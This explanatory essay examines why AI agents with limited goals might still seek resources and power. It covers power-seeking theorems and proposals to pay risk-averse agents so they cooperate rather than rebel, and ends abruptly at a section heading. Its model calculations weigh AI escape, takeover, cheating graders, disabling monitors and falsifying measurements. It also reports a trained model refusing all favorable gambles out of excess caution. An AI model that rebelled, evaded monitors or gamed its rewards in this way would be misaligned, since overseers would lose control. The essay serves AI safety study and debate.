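Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with a limited goal would usually still gather resources. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In a footnote, he considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to test repeatedly whether they meet the specifications. Each batch of tests helps less than the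 one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

Extra resources can also protect what an agent already has. Bostrom imagines an AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use material from other solar systems to build defenses around the planet, or computers to work out how best to use the planet's own resources. An agent whose goal concerns only a small region may therefore still expand beyond it. If the agent can build a space probe that copies itself, a single launch is enough to keep the expansion going, so even a tiny benefit could justify it.

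Bostrom attaches conditions to this argument. The agent with 32 paperclips keeps testing only if gathering resources has no relevant downside for it. Agents that can't easily acquire or use resources may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort, and so may agents that compete with others of similar power.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a book warning that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the book's online supplement, extends the argument to agents with many goals. People want only so much oxygen, and divers don't usually stockpile it. But most people would also keep improving the world if that were easy, so their desires as a whole have no limit. An AI would likewise have a use for all available resources if just one of its goals had no upper limit, could never be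 achieved with certainty, or required it to defend something forever. Even an AI that only had to paint one car red could go on guarding the car to prevent anyone from repainting it.

The more goals an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one is impossible to satisfy. If an agent had 100 goals, each with an independent 1% chance of being impossible to satisfy, the probability of having at least one such goal would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the agent would gather more resources for that goal only if the benefit outweighed the drawbacks. If another unit of resources would add 0.00001 to the agent's score through that goal, but acquiring it would lower its score by 0.0001, the agent would not acquire it.

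### How much checking is worth doing?

A small model shows how much depends on cost. Suppose the agent has made its paperclips, but there is a 5% chance that something is wrong with the order. Each unit of resources it spends on checking and repairs halves that chance, so after r units the probability of failure is

F(r) = 0.05 × 2^(−r).

An agent that maximizes its chance of success never stops checking, because each unit of checking raises that chance slightly. The tenth unit adds about 0.00005 and the hundredth adds about 4 × 10⁻³².

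Now suppose the objective also subtracts 0.0001 for each unit. The agent maximizes 1 − F(r) − 0.0001r, so it stops when a little more checking reduces the risk by exactly as much as it costs:

0.05 × ln 2 × 2^(−r) = 0.0001.

This gives 2^r ≈ 347, or r ≈ 8.4. An agent that needs only a 99% chance of success can stop much earlier, when F(r) = 0.01. Then 2^r = 5 and r ≈ 2.3.

| Agent's rule | Units of checking | Chance of failure |
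| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximize the chance of success, at no cost | No limit | Approaches 0 |
| Same, at a cost of 0.0001 per unit | 8.4 | 0.00014 |
| Same, at a cost of 0.0000001 per unit | 18.4 | 0.00000014 |
| Accept any chance of at least 99% | 2.3 or more | 0.01 or less |

The last agent has no reason to go beyond 2.3 units, but its acceptance rule also permits a plan that uses 50 million.

The third row is somewhat reassuring, because making resources 1,000 times cheaper adds only ten units of checking. That result depends on how quickly checking reduces the risk. If r units reduced it only to 0.05/(1 + r), the agent would use about 21 units at the higher cost and about 706 at the lower one. The faster decline in the third row requires checks that fail independently. Weighing a box repeatedly on the same faulty scale soon stops helping, which gives the agent a reason to find another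 scale.

The model also assumes that success lasts once secured. Suppose a car must stay red but has a 1% chance of changing color each year. It has a 99% chance of staying red for a year, but only a 37% chance of staying red for a century. To have a 99% chance over a century, the agent must reduce the yearly risk to about 0.01%, and over 10,000 years to about 0.0001%. If the car must stay red forever, no constant yearly risk above zero is small enough. Even an agent that accepts a 1% chance of failure would then have to keep strengthening its defenses, so accepting some risk of failure helps only if the task has an end.

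### Why most goals can favor keeping options open

The certainty argument starts with a known goal, but Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, has studied what agents tend to do across many possible goals. In 2021 he and four colleagues proved that, in certain environments, most goals make it optimal to stay active and keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the result doesn't require agents to choose the best option.

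Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. A maximizer chooses the ending worth 10, while a satisficer picks with equal probability among the endings worth at least 5. The table lists all six orders, with the maximizer's choice and the satisficer's chance of survival.

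| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Satisficer's chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives | 1 |

The maximizer survives under four of the six orders. The satisficer never favors death and sometimes favors survival, and its average chance of surviving is also two in three. Changing the threshold doesn't alter that average, because two of the three endings require Pac-Man to be alive.

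Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* if changing its inputs in this way can redirect its choice. Swapping the scores of death and the cherry turns a goal that favors death into one that favors the cherry, and swapping the scores of death and the apple turns it into one that favors the apple. In general, suppose each setting that leads a rule to choose from set A has n counterparts that lead it to choose from set B, and no two of the A settings share a counterpart. Then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. For the maximizer, n is 2. Turner and Tadepalli call moving toward the larger set power-seeking, because a living Pac-Man can do more than a dead one.

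For a paperclip agent, A might contain the endings in which it fills the order and stops, and B the far more numerous endings in which it first takes over more machines. The theorem thus formalizes the risk of picking at random among good-enough plans. In a forum post also titled *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner says the theorems cover satisficers as he formalized them, and quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over plans.

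The theorem does not always apply to a quantilizer that starts from human behavior. Suppose people choose to stop 98% of the time and choose each of two other endings 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will stop at least 80% of the time, even if stopping has the lowest score, because the other two endings make up a fifth of the top 10% it samples from. With q = 0.01 it would always take the highest-scoring ending, so the theorem would apply. Turner and Tadepalli's example of a rule that isn't retargetable is one that makes the same choice whatever the scores are.

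The theorem also requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one once the endings are relabeled, because having more options is not enough. Suppose going left leads to ending 1 for certain, while going right offers two gambles. One has a 70% chance of ending 2 and a 30% chance of ending 3, and the other reverses these odds. If the endings are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, a maximizer goes left whenever ending 1 is worth 10 or 9, because the better gamble is then worth at most 7. Going left is therefore best under four of the six orders, although going right offers twice as many options. The requirement may not hold for an agent that can have 100 paperclips for certain but would have only gambles to choose from if it expanded.

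The theorem is about agents that choose among endings they can reliably reach. An agent that played Pac-Man by pressing buttons at random would probably run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli extend the analysis to training by treating the whole training process as the decision rule and the reward as its input. They speculate that training will become more retargetable as it improves, since a better process can teach an agent to reach more of the outcomes its designers might reward.

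### Does gathering resources mean disempowering people?

An agent can keep its options open without coming close to taking control of the world. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power could be useful for many goals even if few agents pursue it. The argument for catastrophe also depends on agents seeking enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and they could seek some power without seeking that much. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

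The worked model supports Thorstad's distinction between some power and catastrophic power. The agent in the model has a reason to use 8.4 units of checking, but a unit could be a second look inside the box or control of another factory. The certainty argument becomes alarming only if taking large amounts of resources still reduces the risk noticeably, or if the agent gives up almost nothing by taking them.

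The bank example is less comforting for an agent whose objective counts only paperclips. It has no other values to hold it back, so it will rob the bank whenever that raises its chance of having 100. Thorstad would expect agents with more goals to be safer, since some of those goals could be reasons not to hurt people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite, because each extra goal could be one that the agent can never fully satisfy. Which effect is stronger depends on what the goals are and how much weight the agent gives them.

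Thorstad also questions how much Turner's theorems imply about disempowerment. In the 2021 paper, power means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save whales seeks power. Turner and his colleagues conjectured that agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but that doesn't follow from a tendency to keep options open. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a possible tendency to preserve options, but argues that disempowering people might close some of them, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

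Another objection concerns how the argument counts states. In the 2021 model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so few goals favor it. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave. There it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there, so designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because counting sheep in a thousand ways is hardly different from being off, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents would do.

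This is a strong objection to treating the count as a forecast. Thorstad adds that swapping the scores of outcomes is little evidence of which goals an agent could easily have had. He assigns a positive value to helping an old lady across the street and a strongly negative value to robbing her. Swapping the two values gives another possible set of preferences, but he didn't avoid those preferences by luck, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to choose a crime. A designer who writes a capped score likewise doesn't pick it at random from all possible scores. But designers don't know exactly what goals training will produce, and Turner's result is still a reason not to assume that a goal is safe just because the agent's decision rule doesn't maximize.

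Thorstad doubts that a capable language model would misread its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* made a similar point about the instruction to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. The commenter argued that an AI that couldn't understand the second half couldn't be expected to understand "make ten paperclips" either. The summary's reply to this kind of argument is that an AI may know what people mean and still have a different goal. GPT-4o's answer shows that a model needn't reduce a plain-language instruction to a bare objective, but what a model says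 about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do with real machines.

### Goals with a limited scope

Expected-utility theory doesn't require an agent to care about the whole world or the distant future. Chess programs search very hard for winning moves, but only among legal ones, so seizing another computer isn't an option even though more computing power would help them win. Omohundro's robot is dangerous because it can also act outside the game.

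A utility function can also score an agent's own actions. Suppose an agent gets 1 point if it fills an order by Friday, spends no more than $20 and buys only from approved shops, and 0 otherwise. This agent can satisfy all the consistency axioms, but it scores 0 if it goes over budget, so it has no use for money that it isn't allowed to spend.

Bostrom's agent cares only about its home planet, but it is still free to use anything else as a means to its goal. Limits on an agent's actions or budget matter more because they restrict the means themselves. Such limits are easy to write for chess, where the rules list every legal move. They are harder to write for an agent that runs machines, hires contractors and writes software, since any of these can have effects that the rules don't cover. The agent with the $20 budget could still use unlimited computing time to look for the surest way to fill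 the order, unless its objective limits that too.

### What makes the pressure weaker

Penalizing resource use works in the model because the 0.0001 penalty is part of the agent's objective. The market price of steel wouldn't discourage an agent that didn't care about money, and an agent that stole the steel wouldn't pay for it. The penalty therefore has to apply to all the resources the agent uses, however it gets them.

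The charge for resources also has to cover whatever the agent's equipment uses. At 8.4 units of checking, the remaining risk and the cost of checking add up to about 0.00099. The agent would prefer a machine that gathered resources and checked the order without end for a one-time cost of 0.0009. Bostrom's self-copying probe gets around the cost of expansion in the same way. Charging for each unit the machine uses would remove the advantage, but someone would have to be able to measure that use.

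A deadline limits what an agent can do with resources. If the order is due in five hours and each unit of checking takes an hour, the agent stops after five units, with a 0.16% chance of failure. Taking over a second factory won't help if that takes a week. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill both make long-term investments in infrastructure less attractive. However, an agent that can run a million checks at once needs less time, and a deadline gives it a reason to take whatever resources it can get quickly.

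Discounting the future limits an agent's resource gathering less reliably than a deadline does. Suppose an agent discounts the future by 10% a year and can spend 1 unit at any time to gain 2 immediately. If it does this 50 years from now, the unit spent is worth about 0.005 today and the 2 gained are worth about 0.010, so the agent still plans to do it. Bostrom makes this point about space probes, since discounting reduces the present value of the resources spent on a future launch along with its benefits. Discounting does discourage slow investments. If the gain came ten years after the spending, the 2 units would be worth only 0.70 when the agent had to spend 1, so it would decline.

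Accepting a failure rate of 1% makes 2.3 units of checking enough, but it doesn't make the agent stop there. Combining it with a small charge does. Suppose the agent maximizes

min(1 − F(r), 0.99) − c · r,

where c is the charge per unit. Below 2.3 units, more checking is worthwhile as long as c is less than about 0.0069. Above 2.3 units, it only costs the agent something. The agent therefore stops at 2.3 whether the charge is 0.001 or a billionth, so the designer doesn't need to know the right charge, and cheaper resources don't lead to more checking. With a charge alone, the agent in the table went from 8.4 units to 18.4 when resources became cheaper.

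This combination has some of the known weaknesses of thresholds. It can violate independence, it leaves no margin for error in the agent's model, and it gives the agent a reason to use extraordinary methods if ordinary ones can't reach 99% and the penalty is low enough.

Penalizing an agent for making too many paperclips removes one reason to gather steel, but it can increase the need for checking. If one paperclip in 100 is faulty, a batch of 100 has at least one faulty paperclip about 63% of the time. An agent that needs at least 100 good paperclips can make five spares, which gives it more than a 99.9% chance of having enough. An agent that must deliver exactly 100 good paperclips has to inspect them. A target range with room for a few spares avoids the need to inspect, but it doesn't limit how many machines the agent uses to count.

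The penalty can instead apply to resources or side effects. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made an exception to the certainty argument for goals that penalize plans with excessively wide effects. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested limiting the total energy an agent may use, including all activity under its control. Such a limit would stop even an agent that wanted perfect certainty, provided the agent couldn't evade the measurement. But an agent could stay within its energy limit while persuading people to use their own energy to do the work, and influence is harder to measure than energy. Another approach is to make extra resources worth little to the agent. People could then, for instance, pay a risk-averse agent to cooperate.

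## Making extra resources worth little to the agent

In June 2026 the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, proposed training AI agents to be *risk-averse in resources*. Each extra dollar or hour of computing time would be worth much less to such an agent than the one before, whatever else it wanted. For example, it would choose a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip between $100 and nothing.

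Thornley and MacAskill intend this as a backup in case other training goes wrong. Suppose a developer tries to train an agent to follow instructions but ends up with one that wants paperclips for their own sake. If the agent starts making them openly, the developer will retrain it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to escape human control and take over. The developer can give it something to lose by paying it for its work, letting it spend the money on paperclips after some vetting, and stopping the payments if it misbehaves.

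The developer can't afford to pay an agent not to attempt a takeover if the agent values resources in proportion to their quantity. An agent that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as its wage. A sufficiently risk-averse agent with the same odds would settle for a few hundred dollars.

### How large a payment is enough?

Thornley and MacAskill recommend the saturating curve from earlier, applied to the agent's own wealth instead of the number of paperclips it makes:

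u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is what the agent owns plus the present value of its future payments, and a larger α makes the curve flatten sooner. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA, because the agent's wealth doesn't affect how it judges a given gamble. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the first $100 adds 0.63 to the agent's utility, the second adds 0.23 and the tenth adds less than 0.0001.

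Suppose the agent sees a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed and bring it practically unlimited wealth, and expects to end up with nothing if it fails. Rebelling then has an expected utility of 0.5. If the agent cooperates, people have promised it x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. Cooperating is better when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This simplifies to e^(0.01x) > 51, or x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393. So the agent prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything. If it discounts future payments by 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth $394 to it.

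More generally, if the agent expects payment with probability p and a successful rebellion with probability q, the payment has to exceed

(1/α) × ln(p / (p − q)).

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed, α = 0.01 | Payment needed, α = 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | $81 | $811,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | $460 | $4.60 million |
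| 0.98 | 0.99 | None is enough | None is enough |

The agent in this example is a maximizer, and no amount of money is enough for it. It prefers $1,001 to $1,000, but it won't take much risk to get the extra dollar. A satisficer that accepted any plan with at least a 50% chance of $394 could either rebel or cooperate, since both plans meet that standard. The risk-averse agent compares the two plans and chooses the slightly surer one.

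The agent's bounded utility still gives it a reason to seek certainty, like the agents that keep checking their paperclips, and the proposal tries to use this. If the agent is sure of being paid $800, its utility is already 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%.

The developer doesn't need to set α precisely. At α = 0.000001, the agent is close to risk-neutral about small sums. For example, it is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a coin flip between $2,001 and nothing. But it still prefers a 51% chance of about $3.9 million to a 50% chance of the universe. That amounts to a wage of about $1,000 a day, which the developer could afford if the agent's work is valuable enough.

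A very large α causes a different problem. Suppose the agent can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing has 0.09. At α = 0.1, cooperating has 0.51 and stealing has 0.63, so the agent steals. It switches from cooperating to stealing when α rises above about 0.072.

### Would repetition wear the caution away?

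Preferring $394 to a slightly smaller chance of getting the universe looks unwise, and a sophisticated agent might reason itself out of that preference. Thornley and MacAskill doubt that it would, partly because CARA satisfies the consistency axioms. Their other reason concerns repeated gambles. Many people would refuse to bet $100 against $200 on one coin flip but would accept 100 such flips, because the average gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall is less than one in 1,000. An agent that reasoned this way might start taking risks once it noticed how many decisions it would face.

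A CARA agent doesn't reason this way. It accepts a gamble X only if the average of e^(−αX) is below 1. For the single flip at α = 0.01, that average is

0.5 × e^(−2) + 0.5 × e^(1) ≈ 1.43,

so it refuses. For independent gambles taken together, the averages multiply. One hundred flips give 1.43 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is far above 1, so the agent refuses those too. The calculation is the same for 100 copies of the agent that each face one flip and care about their combined winnings. The copies have no reason to agree to take the risk together.

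This removes two reasons to abandon the preference, though real AI systems would only approximate the curve. It also shows how extreme the preference is, since the agent turns down an excellent series of bets to avoid a tiny chance of losing $10,000.

### When a catastrophe is possible

The utility function has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit, so very bad outcomes can dominate the agent's decisions. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an agent whose score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and whose utility follows the same curve with α = 0.01. A score of −2,000 has a utility of about −485 million. The agent would therefore give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

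An agent like this might want to take over the world to make it safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that produces 2,000 red paperclips, and a successful rebellion would prevent it. A rebellion that succeeds half the time leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the agent cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but the agent has a 51% chance of being paid $394, which it can spend on 394 blue paperclips. The chance of a catastrophe without payment is 49% of 20%, or 9.8%. On this curve, 394 blue paperclips make the catastrophe about 51 times less bad, so the agent still narrowly prefers to cooperate.

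The example depends on a small payment being useful even during a catastrophe. A critic described an adversary who threatens to launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth unless the agent helps it. No wage would make up for that. Thornley replied that developers could promise extra money to agents that report threats, and that agents would find developers more credible than strangers, whose messages might be tests. This reply is plausible for ordinary blackmail but weaker for a winner-take-all conflict, where money is useless until the agent has enough to win. Thornley concedes that caution about resources could disappear in such a conflict, but he thinks an agent is unlikely to be sure it is in one.

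The same fear of catastrophe can make an agent disobey. An agent that is 50% sure of receiving and spending its pay during a catastrophe will follow instructions that double the overall risk of one. If it is 90% sure, it will tolerate a tenfold increase. It would have to be 99.9% sure to follow an instruction that raised a very small risk a thousandfold. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal such as maximizing human welfare. In the worst case, an agent with that goal might cause human extinction to rule out a worse fate.

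### Can a cautious agent do ambitious work?

Another critic objected that useful agents have to take risks, since an AI that is effectively running a company with trillions of dollars can't refuse every bet that might lose $100. Thornley answered that the caution applies only to the agent's own resources. Forethought compares the agent to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but whose bonus scheme encourages bolder trades with the fund's money.

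In one simple scheme, the developer pays the agent either $400 or nothing, and the chance of the $400 rises in proportion to the company's profit. The agent's expected utility is then proportional to the company's average profit, so the agent is risk-neutral about the company's money. The developer must measure profit correctly, and the agent has a reason to falsify the measurement if it can.

This matters most for work that people can't easily check, such as AI safety research. The critic argued that payment can only get work as good as people can measure. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can judge the work. With the earlier probabilities and a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment due in five years would have to be about $633 instead of $394. The agent must then believe that people will still be around to pay, will judge the work fairly and will keep their word.

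A rich agent might also stop working. Thornley and MacAskill point out that a flatter utility curve alone doesn't make an agent lazy, since the agent will still choose more money over less, all else equal. But if it also dislikes effort even slightly, an extra dollar may no longer be worth working for. They suggest training the agent to work equally hard at every level of wealth.

No payment can restrain an agent that is more certain of taking over than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and hope to make deals with weaker agents first, paying them to reveal hidden goals or help make later systems safe. Some critics think this might only delay a rebellion until it is more likely to succeed. Thornley answers that developers could obtain a lot of evidence and research in the meantime. The proposal is therefore a way to gain time, and its value depends on how developers use that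 time.

A critic also pointed out that the developer could cut off the agent's money through error or a change of policy. Over many years, that risk might add up to more than the risk of one escape attempt. Thornley replied that the agent cares mostly about its next $400, which it will probably receive before anything goes wrong. This seems right if the agent can spend its pay as it receives it, on things nobody will take back. But if its savings stay in an account the developer controls, it has more to lose as they grow, and so a stronger reason to move them out of the developer's reach.

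### Does caution learned on small bets survive large ones?

Thornley and MacAskill want to train agents with real resources, although an artificial score would be cheaper. An agent trained to be cautious about points might still value paperclips in proportion to their number, and so have the same reason to rebel as before. One of their methods adds payments to ordinary *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by receiving rewards. The developer sets each payment so that its utility on the CARA curve is proportional to the reward. If a reward of 5 earns about $69, for example, a reward of 9 earns about $230. Training the agent to get more reward then also trains it to act as if it had the CARA curve. The method fails if a task has only two possible payments, because every agent would try for the larger one.

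Real payments have to be small, both to save money and to avoid giving the agent power. But small bets can't fully show how an agent will treat large ones. For example, CARA with α = 0.01 and the utility function ln(1 + w/60) both value a coin flip between $100 and nothing at $38, and their values for other chances of winning $100 stay within about a dollar of each other. But the logarithmic function never levels off. An agent with that function would prefer a 50% chance of $500, and certainly a 50% chance of the universe, to a 51% chance of $394.

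*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) presents a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD. It allows training only on gambles with prizes up to $100, then tests language models on prizes up to $10 million and on "astronomical" prizes many times larger than the world economy. Each test question asks the model to imagine that it is an artificial agent with its own bank account. A "cooperate" option is best for an agent with α = 0.01, while a riskier "rebel" option has a higher average payout.

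Before training, the language model Qwen3-8B chose the cooperate option in about 2% of the astronomical cases. The table shows the rate after each kind of training.

| Method | How it works | Cooperate rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked answers that use the CARA curve | 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but some questions have two or more equally good answers | 70% |
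| Preference optimization | The model learns from pairs of answers, one cautious and one risk-neutral | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity | 39% |

A conference abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly lower rates for the first three methods (65%, 67% and 46%) and mixed results for steering, which did poorly on Qwen models and better on Llama models. It reports that the learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude.

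This is a large effect, given that the model never saw a prize above $100 in training, but it is nowhere near enough for a safety measure. The best versions still chose the rebel option about 30% of the time. If an agent had ten independent opportunities to rebel and took each with probability 0.3, it would rebel at least once 97% of the time. The models were also small, and they chose between imaginary prizes in a format much like that of their training problems. A model could learn to solve such problems without becoming cautious about anything else.

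### Describing a cautious character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to avoid this by training on a description of a character instead of worked gambles. They wrote 12 versions of a short "constitution", a list of first-person statements about the model's attitude to risk. All of them specified the CARA curve with α = 0.01. The versions differed in three ways:

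- They included no worked examples, two or four.
- They described what the model is like ("I am risk-averse") or gave it procedures to follow in certain situations.
- Some also listed the curve's value at several amounts of money.

The training uses two copies of the same model. The first, the student, answers a question without seeing the constitution. The second has the constitution in its instructions and calculates its own probability of writing each word of the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward those of the second copy, so that the student behaves more as if it had the constitution too. The 960 training questions were open-ended, such as whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one with a 20% raise. None used the benchmark's format, a menu of numbered gambles.

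The next table gives the average cooperate rate on medium, high and astronomical stakes. It uses the best of the 12 constitutions for each model, which slightly overstates how well character training works, and the best of three methods from Zhang and colleagues, none of which was steering.

| Model | Before training | After character training | With the constitution in its instructions | Best method trained on gambles |
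| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 89% |

All four models could act out the character when the constitution was in their prompt, but only the two Gemma models fully absorbed it. For all four, statements about what the model is like worked better than procedures. Extra worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training mattered more than most wording details, and the Gemma models barely changed until they had trained on a few million tokens (words or pieces of words).

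The pattern reversed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer piece of work or replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely". The two Qwen students made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the same models trained on gambles. On the Gemma models, however, the best methods trained on gambles did better than character training. One possible reason for the Qwen result is that models are instructed to think briefly and not explain their calculations in the original benchmark, whereas under the constitutions they should write the calculation out. The new questions left room to do so. When asked to divide a budget, the smaller Qwen student typically wrote nearly 4,000 tokens before it answered.

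Gemma-4-31B had the highest score in the table and the clearest case of too much caution. One test included 64 gambles that an agent with α = 0.01 should accept. The model accepted all of them before training and none afterward. When asked how much of a budget to put into a favorable gamble, it typically answered "0" without doing any calculation. With the constitution in its instructions, the same model accepted all 64 gambles, so the error came from the training process, not the constitution. This is a problem for the payment scheme because excessive caution makes an agent prefer a small, sure theft to a larger but less certain wage.

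Training also made the models more likely to prefer short-term rewards. The average rate of short-term answers rose from 33% to 72% on Qwen3.8-27B and from 7% to 26% on Gemma-4-31B. Part of the effect on the Qwen model may have nothing to do with risk, since training it to play the friendly keeper of a small-town mineral museum raised the rate to 53%. After the same training, Gemma-4-31B's rate was 6%. If the tendency carries over to real payments, deferred wages will cost more. An agent that discounted the future by 50% a year would want nearly $3,000 in five years, compared with $633 at a 10% discount rate.

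Other side effects were milder, with general knowledge scores hardly changing and the measured inclination to seek power changing only modestly. On Gemma-4-31B, caution about money carried over well to hours of computing time but hardly at all to a user's money. Dhoot and colleagues count the second result as weak transfer, but it suits Thornley and MacAskill, who want the agent to be cautious only with what it owns.

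### Satisfying preferences the agent already has

Developers may not need to train a new attitude to resources if an AI's unwanted preferences are already easy to satisfy. Alex Mallen argues this in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026). For instance, training might give a model a preference for high scores from whoever grades its work. If the model can get them only by cheating or disabling a monitor, it has a reason to do so. Developers can remove that reason by giving it the high score whenever they haven't caught it undermining their control. Mallen compares this to hunger, which seldom makes people dangerous unless they have to lie or steal to eat.

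Mallen proposes an experiment to find out how much reward is enough. The developer gives the model a real task and a choice between two deals. The first is a guaranteed reward, such as a score or a sum of money, perhaps with a bonus for good work. The second is a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing the model most prefers and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome it would get if caught misbehaving. The developer adjusts the guaranteed reward until the model is indifferent between the two deals, then gives it that reward as long as it appears to cooperate.

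If the model has only cheap preferences and is 90% confident that the developer will pay, it should rebel only if it thinks its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. This threshold doesn't depend on the model having a particular utility curve, but it does assume that the model treats a lottery set up by researchers like the uncertain prospects of a real rebellion. A model that is overconfident about its own abilities might not do so.

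The model also has to reveal what it wants. When Mallen tried a version of the experiment on Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus, it generally denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it declined both deals. A model might hide its preferences because it expects developers to disapprove or doubts that they will honor the deal, or it might have none of the kind Mallen is looking for. Some preferences don't suit the experiment, such as a wish to be stored permanently, since the developer can't honestly grant that in one trial and refuse it in the next.

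Satisfied models may also try less hard. A model that already has its high score might give up after its code fails a test for the tenth time. Redwood Research suggests measuring this before the model is widely used and correcting it with a little more training, but that training could make the model harder to satisfy. But a model whose score is already secure might do more honest work on tasks nobody can grade properly.

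The most serious limit concerns goals that take a lot to satisfy. Suppose 90% of a model's unwanted motivation is a desire for high scores and 10% is a desire for power. Satisfying the desire for scores leaves the desire for power with more influence over what the model does, although the model still risks losing its rewards if developers catch it. Mallen concludes that in some cases this is a decisive reason not to satisfy the desire for scores, and that the approach won't hold back AI systems far more powerful than humanity. Risk aversion about resources is meant to address the remaining goals, since it would let a developer outweigh even a desire for power with a modest offer. But the developer would have to know that the risk aversion had survived training and would hold at stakes too high to test safely.

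## Rewarding, training and testing an agent that should stop at enough

Developers can offer wages and deals to an agent that already exists, but during training they shape an agent with rewards. For an agent that should stop at 100 paperclips, the simplest reward is 1 if it reaches 100 and 0 if it doesn't. Firms have long paid salespeople in much the same way, and economists have measured how the salespeople respond.

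### Why firms pay for reaching a quota

*Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021) cites surveys in which 72% to 80% of firms gave their salespeople bonuses and 89% set them quotas. One reason firms use bonuses is that they can be a cheap way to get someone to work hard. Suppose a worker makes either 70 or 110 boxes a month. Hard work raises the chance of making 110 from 0.2 to 0.8, but the worker wants $30 for the extra trouble. The employer can't see how hard the worker tries and can't fine the worker after a bad month.

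If the employer pays a bonus for passing 100 boxes, hard work raises the worker's chance of getting it by 60 percentage points. A $50 bonus is then enough to make hard work worthwhile, and it costs the employer $40 on average. If the employer pays by the box, the rate has to be $1.25, because hard work adds an average of 24 boxes. That costs $127.50 on average, most of which pays for the first 70 boxes, which the worker would have made anyway. Paul Oyer showed in 2000 that a quota with a bonus can be the most efficient contract under conditions like these, provided the worker doesn't mind risk.

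Kuhn and Yu studied 103 clothing shops in China where each sales team earned a bonus, worth about 3.5% of monthly pay, for matching the shop's sales in the same month of the previous year. Teams that began the last day of the month within reach of a threshold sold more that day on average, and monthly sales clustered at the level that earned the bonus. They also clustered at two higher levels where only the commission rate went up. Standard theory predicts the opposite, since a team that has just reached a higher rate has more reason to keep selling. Kuhn and Yu think the teams adopted these levels as shared goals. An AI agent may have no such motive, so this evidence applies to it only in part.

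The saving in wages doesn't apply to training, because a training reward is only a number and costs nothing to hand out. But quotas distort behavior in the same ways regardless of what the reward costs.

### Gambling just below the line

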